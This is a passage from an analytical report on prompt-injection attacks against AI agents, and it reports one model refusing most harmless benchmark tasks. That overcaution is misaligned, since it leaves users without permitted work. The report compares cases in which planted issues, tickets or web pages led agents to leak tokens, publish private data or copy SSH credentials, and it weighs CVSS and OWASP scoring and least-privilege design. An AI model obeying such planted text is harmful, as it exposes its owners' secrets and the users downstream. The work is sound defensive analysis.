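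CaMeL's effect on task completion also seems to shrink as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Relying on the model's own caution can also reduce task completion. Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

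Willison's comparison with SQL injection is too harsh in one respect. Parameterised queries solve that problem without making the database less useful, so a programmer has no excuse for accepting a 1 percent failure rate. Nobody has a way to solve prompt injection without making agents less useful. A team whose agent completes 18 of 48 tasks with the policies on will probably turn them off.

But he is right that a low average offers little protection when one success is enough. The classifier that did so much better than Anthropic's testers still let 116 dangerous commands through. It seems reasonable to put strict rules on the few calls that could do serious damage, such as publishing a release or sending a secret, and to use filters for the many others.

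Neither approach handles a request to pay the bill in a file. If an attacker has replaced the bill, a strict design must either block every payment based on the file or allow payment to whatever account number it contains. A filter may not flag the forged bill, because it looks like any other. Restricting the payment key to approved suppliers, as the furniture shop's owner could, would still help.

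## What decided how bad each case was

A spending limit on a payment key caps the loss even when a forged bill completely fools the assistant. A better model makes an injection less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce the damage if one does.

Suppose the furniture shop's account holds £20,000, and a stranger makes 100 independent attempts in one day, each with a 1 percent chance of success. He has about a 63 percent chance of emptying the account, so the owner's expected loss is about £12,700. A model ten times harder to fool reduces the expected loss to about £1,900, but she still loses everything if he gets through. If she keeps the old model and sets a £200 daily limit, her expected loss is about £130 and she can't lose more than £200 that day.

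GitGuardian (2026) also argues that whether an incident starts depends on the trick, while the agent's access determines how much damage follows. The company sells tools that find exposed credentials, so this view suits its business, but the cases support it.

Model robustness mostly changes the likelihood of a successful attack and least privilege mostly changes the consequences, but the two overlap. A robust model can limit the damage by refusing a later step, such as posting the Supabase tokens after reading them. Least privilege can make an attack impossible, and it can also make one less likely, because attackers try harder when there is more to gain.

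### The four cases compared

Direct authority is what the agent's own tools and credentials permit. Indirect authority is what an attacker can reach through that access, for example by using a stolen token on another service.

| Factor | GitHub connector | Supabase | Cline | Build pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could plant text | Anyone with a GitHub account | Any customer | Anyone with a GitHub account | Usually anyone who could open an issue or pull request |
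| What made the agent read it | The owner's request | The developer's request | The new issue itself | Usually the new issue or pull request itself |
| Direct authority | All the owner's repositories | The whole database | A shell, an Anthropic key and write access to issues | A model key, often a GitHub token, and any other secrets on the runner |
| Indirect authority | None shown | Services that accepted the stored tokens | Three publishing tokens | Whatever the stolen keys opened |
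| Secrets the attacker could copy | None shown | The stored tokens | The publishing tokens | The keys on the runner |
| When the access ended | With the session | When someone revoked each token | Eight days after Cline's failed attempt to revoke the npm token | When someone replaced each key |
| What the owner could not undo | The publication of private facts | Anything done with the tokens | Installations on users' machines | Anything done with the keys |
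| Outbound channel | A public pull request | The customer's own ticket | Web requests from the runner | Comments, logs and commits on GitHub; download counts on Hugging Face |
| Who else trusted the output | Nobody, unless the owner accepted the change | Nobody | Everyone who installed Cline's releases | The project's users, if a stolen token could change its code |

Cline's compromise could have harmed the most people, although its agent's listed permissions were probably among the narrowest in these cases. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that Cline has more than five million users, and that a malicious version of its editor extension would have reached everyone with automatic updates. Snyk sells security tools and has a partnership with Cline, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger of Cline's product. Besides the agent's permissions,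 an owner judging how bad a compromise could be needs to consider the systems that share a machine or a cache with the agent and the people who install what those systems produce.

Copied secrets let an attacker do more than private facts do, but their owner can revoke them. The owner in the GitHub demonstration could not make his salary private again. Many people don't revoke leaked secrets, though. GitGuardian reports that 64 percent of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

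Revoking the stolen key may also not be enough, because some keys can be used to create others. GitGuardian describes a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, that created this risk by letting a malicious project start a program with the developer's live AWS credentials.

Whether an agent reads outside text automatically mainly affects how likely an attack is. In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, the attackers had to wait for someone to ask the agent about issues or tickets, but the attacker in the Cline case could start the agent himself, as often as he liked.

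The outbound channel was hard to close because it was often where the attacker had planted the text, and some agents had to post there to do their jobs.

### One injected issue, four set-ups

Suppose a software project has an agent that reads each new issue on its public repository, labels it and posts a first reply. The maintainer also has private repositories. An attacker files an issue containing instructions for the agent to hand over its credentials, publish the private code and alter the public project. Suppose too that the model tries to follow these instructions every time.

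| Set-up | What the attacker gets | What the project gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A stored token for all the maintainer's repositories, and a shell | A copy of the token, which can read and change every repository until someone revokes it | Nothing |
| A one-hour token for this repository's issues, and a shell | An hour in which to relabel issues and post misleading comments, plus anything else the shell can reach | The agent can't consult private code or fix bugs |
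| The broad token in a vault, and a shell | No copy of the token, but the use of everything it permits during the session | Some set-up work, and programs that don't work with the vault |
| Read-only access to this repository, with no shell and no outbound channel | A misleading summary, which only the maintainer sees | The agent can't label issues or reply to them |

With the stored token, the attacker needs to fool the model only once, because he can do the rest without the agent.

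The one-hour token is of little use to a thief, because it gives read access to code that is already public. But a project that keeps its agent's shell access also has to close indirect routes to credentials, like the one from Cline's agent to the publishing tokens.

Even with the vault, the agent can publish a private file, as the agent in GitLost did, or change the project's code, and ending the session would not undo either action.

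The read-only agent is the safest, as long as the maintainer sees its summary as plain text, without images or links that could carry data out. The attacker can still try to deceive the maintainer, for example by making the summary recommend a malicious package.

Many public projects would do better to combine these measures by putting the narrow token in a vault, removing the shell, and letting the agent label and reply. An attacker could then vandalise some issues during a session, which a maintainer could mostly repair, but the attacker couldn't steal a key, read private code or run a program on the runner. The agent would keep most of its usefulness.

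### What a CVSS score captures

Security teams usually rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends partly on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, including whether they need an account or another person's help. It also depends on how much they could read, change or disable. Version 4.0 rates effects on the vulnerable system separately from effects on other systems.

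A CVSS score therefore reflects who can plant text, whether a person has to start the agent, and how much authority is within reach. It can include indirect authority if the scorer knows about it, which in Cline's case would have required noticing the shared cache.

CVSS does less well at measuring what happens after an attack. Version 4.0 has optional entries for whether an attacker can automate the attack, how the system recovers, and how much the attacker gains from a single success. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, says these entries do not change the score. Rapid7 (2023) lists the recovery options as automatic, user and irrecoverable, and INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, defines recovery in terms of performance and availability. Stealing a publishing token doesn't reduce either, so even a completed recovery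 entry would not show how hard the token is to revoke.

The published severity ratings look inconsistent with the cases. Anthropic gave the flaw in Claude Code Security Review a score of 9.4, although a stranger could exploit it only in projects with an unusual setting. OSV lists the official advisory for Cline's unauthorised release as "low" severity, although people did install that release.

Both ratings are defensible because they describe different things. Anthropic's score measures what an attacker could do with the flaw, and a CVSS base score assumes the worst about the threat and the user's environment. The Cline advisory rates only one version of a package, which installed a harmless program, not the stolen token used to publish it. Snyk separates what happened from what could have happened, which is more informative than either rating alone.

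CVSS is also hard to apply to products whose danger depends on how people set them up. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's email. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking". FIRST allows each organisation to adjust a score for its own environment, and agents give organisations more reason to do so. Google's score of 10.0 for Gemini CLI can't reflect whether a particular runner held a deployment key or nothing of value.

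GitGuardian makes a related complaint about the scores given to three flaws in Claude Code that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. Two let a malicious project run code on a developer's machine. The third sent the developer's Anthropic key to an attacker before the developer could decide whether to trust the project. The flaws that ran code received higher scores, although the stolen key gave lasting access. Those scores are reasonable in that code running on the machine could probably have stolen the key too. But GitGuardian is right that CVSS doesn't directly measure how long an attacker can keep using what he steals.

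Bounties are an even worse guide to severity, because each company sets its own rules for paying them. Of the three companies whose tools Guan attacked, Anthropic paid the least, though it had scored the flaw in its tool at 9.4. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, an unsigned article, explains that Anthropic's bounty programme treats flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety.

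The GitHub connector case also had no obvious software flaw for CVSS to rate, because the problem was how the owner had combined several sound products.

### Whether OWASP's scheme does better

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used lists of security risks. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports that OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications moved "excessive agency", which covers agents with more tools, credentials or permissions than they should have, from sixth place to third. For the first time, OWASP based part of the ranking on recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the result and practitioners' opinions for the rest, so the change is only partly evidence of what attackers do.

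Steve Wilson, who co-led the project and works for the security company Exabeam, recommends read-only tools, requests that run with the user's limited permissions, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. This advice addresses authority and whether an action can be undone, which CVSS scores barely reflect. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide from November 2026, also covers identity, access controls and protection while an agent is running.

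OWASP has a separate scoring scheme for agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. The scheme starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to the agent's abilities:

```
AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M
```

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, including the agent's autonomy, its tools, its memory and its ability to change identity. T is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 if the owner has weak protections or none, and falls to 0.67 for strong ones.

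In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, and the ten factors add up to 6.5. The assistant's abilities therefore add about 5 points (7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97), even though it has no external tools. The final score is 7.1, which counts as high. In another example, an agent runs an attacker's code inside a company's systems, and its score rises only from 9.4 to 9.9.

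This happens because the formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the flaws with the lowest CVSS scores rise the most. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and three as high. All ten assume weak protections or none, which partly explains the high AIVSS ratings. OWASP also tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so a team with these ten problems would have to treat seven of them as equally urgent.

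AIVSS also responds weakly to least privilege. One of its ten factors distinguishes read-only tools from broad ones, but at a CVSS score of 9.4, switching to read-only tools lowers the result by only 0.06 points through that factor. Most of the improvement has to come from recalculating the CVSS score. The ten factors don't include whether an agent can copy a secret, how reliably the owner can revoke it, whether the agent's actions can be undone, or which outbound channels it has. An agent whose broad token is in a vault would normally get the same ten values as one that can read the token. Only M can account for the vault, and it can lower a score by at most a third. OWASP calls that limit provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report their results.

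OWASP's accompanying advice is better than the score itself. When the agent's abilities add more points than the original flaw, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools and autonomy instead of concentrating on a patch. That is the right remedy for the GitHub connector, which had no bug to patch. OWASP is also working on a decision tree, which could include questions about whether the owner can revoke a credential or reverse an action. The answers are more useful to an owner setting up an agent than a number that combines them.

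### Browser agents and logged-in accounts

When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with each later request to prove who the user is. An agent that works in the same browser can therefore act as the user on every site where the user is logged in, even if the agent has no API key.

In June 2026, LayerX described an attack on six such agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked each agent to win the game. The last step sent the agent to copy text from another page, which redirected to a repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in. The text was a set of SSH credentials, which programmers use to log in to other machines.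 All six agents copied the credentials and gave them to the game.

The researchers had put the credentials in a plain text file for the test. LayerX doesn't say how many times it tried each agent, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often. LayerX sells browser security and has since become part of Akamai, a larger security and networking company. LayerX had reported the problem to the browser makers between October 2025 and January 2026, so some of the products had probably changed by the time it published. It said that OpenAI had fixed the problem, Perplexity had closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch had failed, and the other three companies had not replied (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

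The factors that separated the other cases apply here too. Anyone who can publish a web page can plant the text, but a user has to ask the agent to play. The agent can act directly in all the user's logged-in accounts, and the SSH credentials also give access to the machines they open. Data leaves through an ordinary web form, and a browser agent can hardly work without submitting forms. If the agent posts a message, the user's colleagues will trust it because it comes from the user's account.

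Such an agent resembles the issue-sorting agent with a broad token in a vault. The attacker in LayerX's test didn't need the cookie because the agent was already using it for him. Logging out of GitHub would stop further misuse of that session, but the copied SSH credentials would keep working until someone revoked them.

Website logins differ from API keys mainly because users can't easily narrow them. GitHub lets an owner limit a token to one repository, but a normal login lets the agent do everything the user can do on the site. The user can instead limit which accounts the browser is logged in to, for example by keeping a separate browser profile for the agent. This is safer, but the user has to log in whenever the agent needs another account.

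LayerX recommends that browser makers let users limit what an agent can reach during a task, with restrictive settings by default. A puzzle on one website doesn't require access to GitHub, so such a limit would have prevented the theft even after the game had fooled the agent. Limits would be a nuisance for tasks that involve many sites, such as comparing prices. LayerX also suggests that the agent ask permission before it reads anything from a logged-in account. Users tire of such requests, but a request to open a work repository during a game is easier to judge than the routine-looking installation commands they approve in coding agents. Its third suggestion is that agents check pages for claims that the normal rules don't apply. This would make attacks less likely to succeed but wouldn't limit the damage if one did, and an attacker could try a different story.

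An attack may also outlast the cookie and any stolen key. The independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes how a malicious page could use a logged-in session to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT would then load that instruction in every later chat, on any device, until the user found and deleted it. Changing the password wouldn't remove it. AIVSS counts long-term memory among its ten factors, but CVSS has no separate measure for it.
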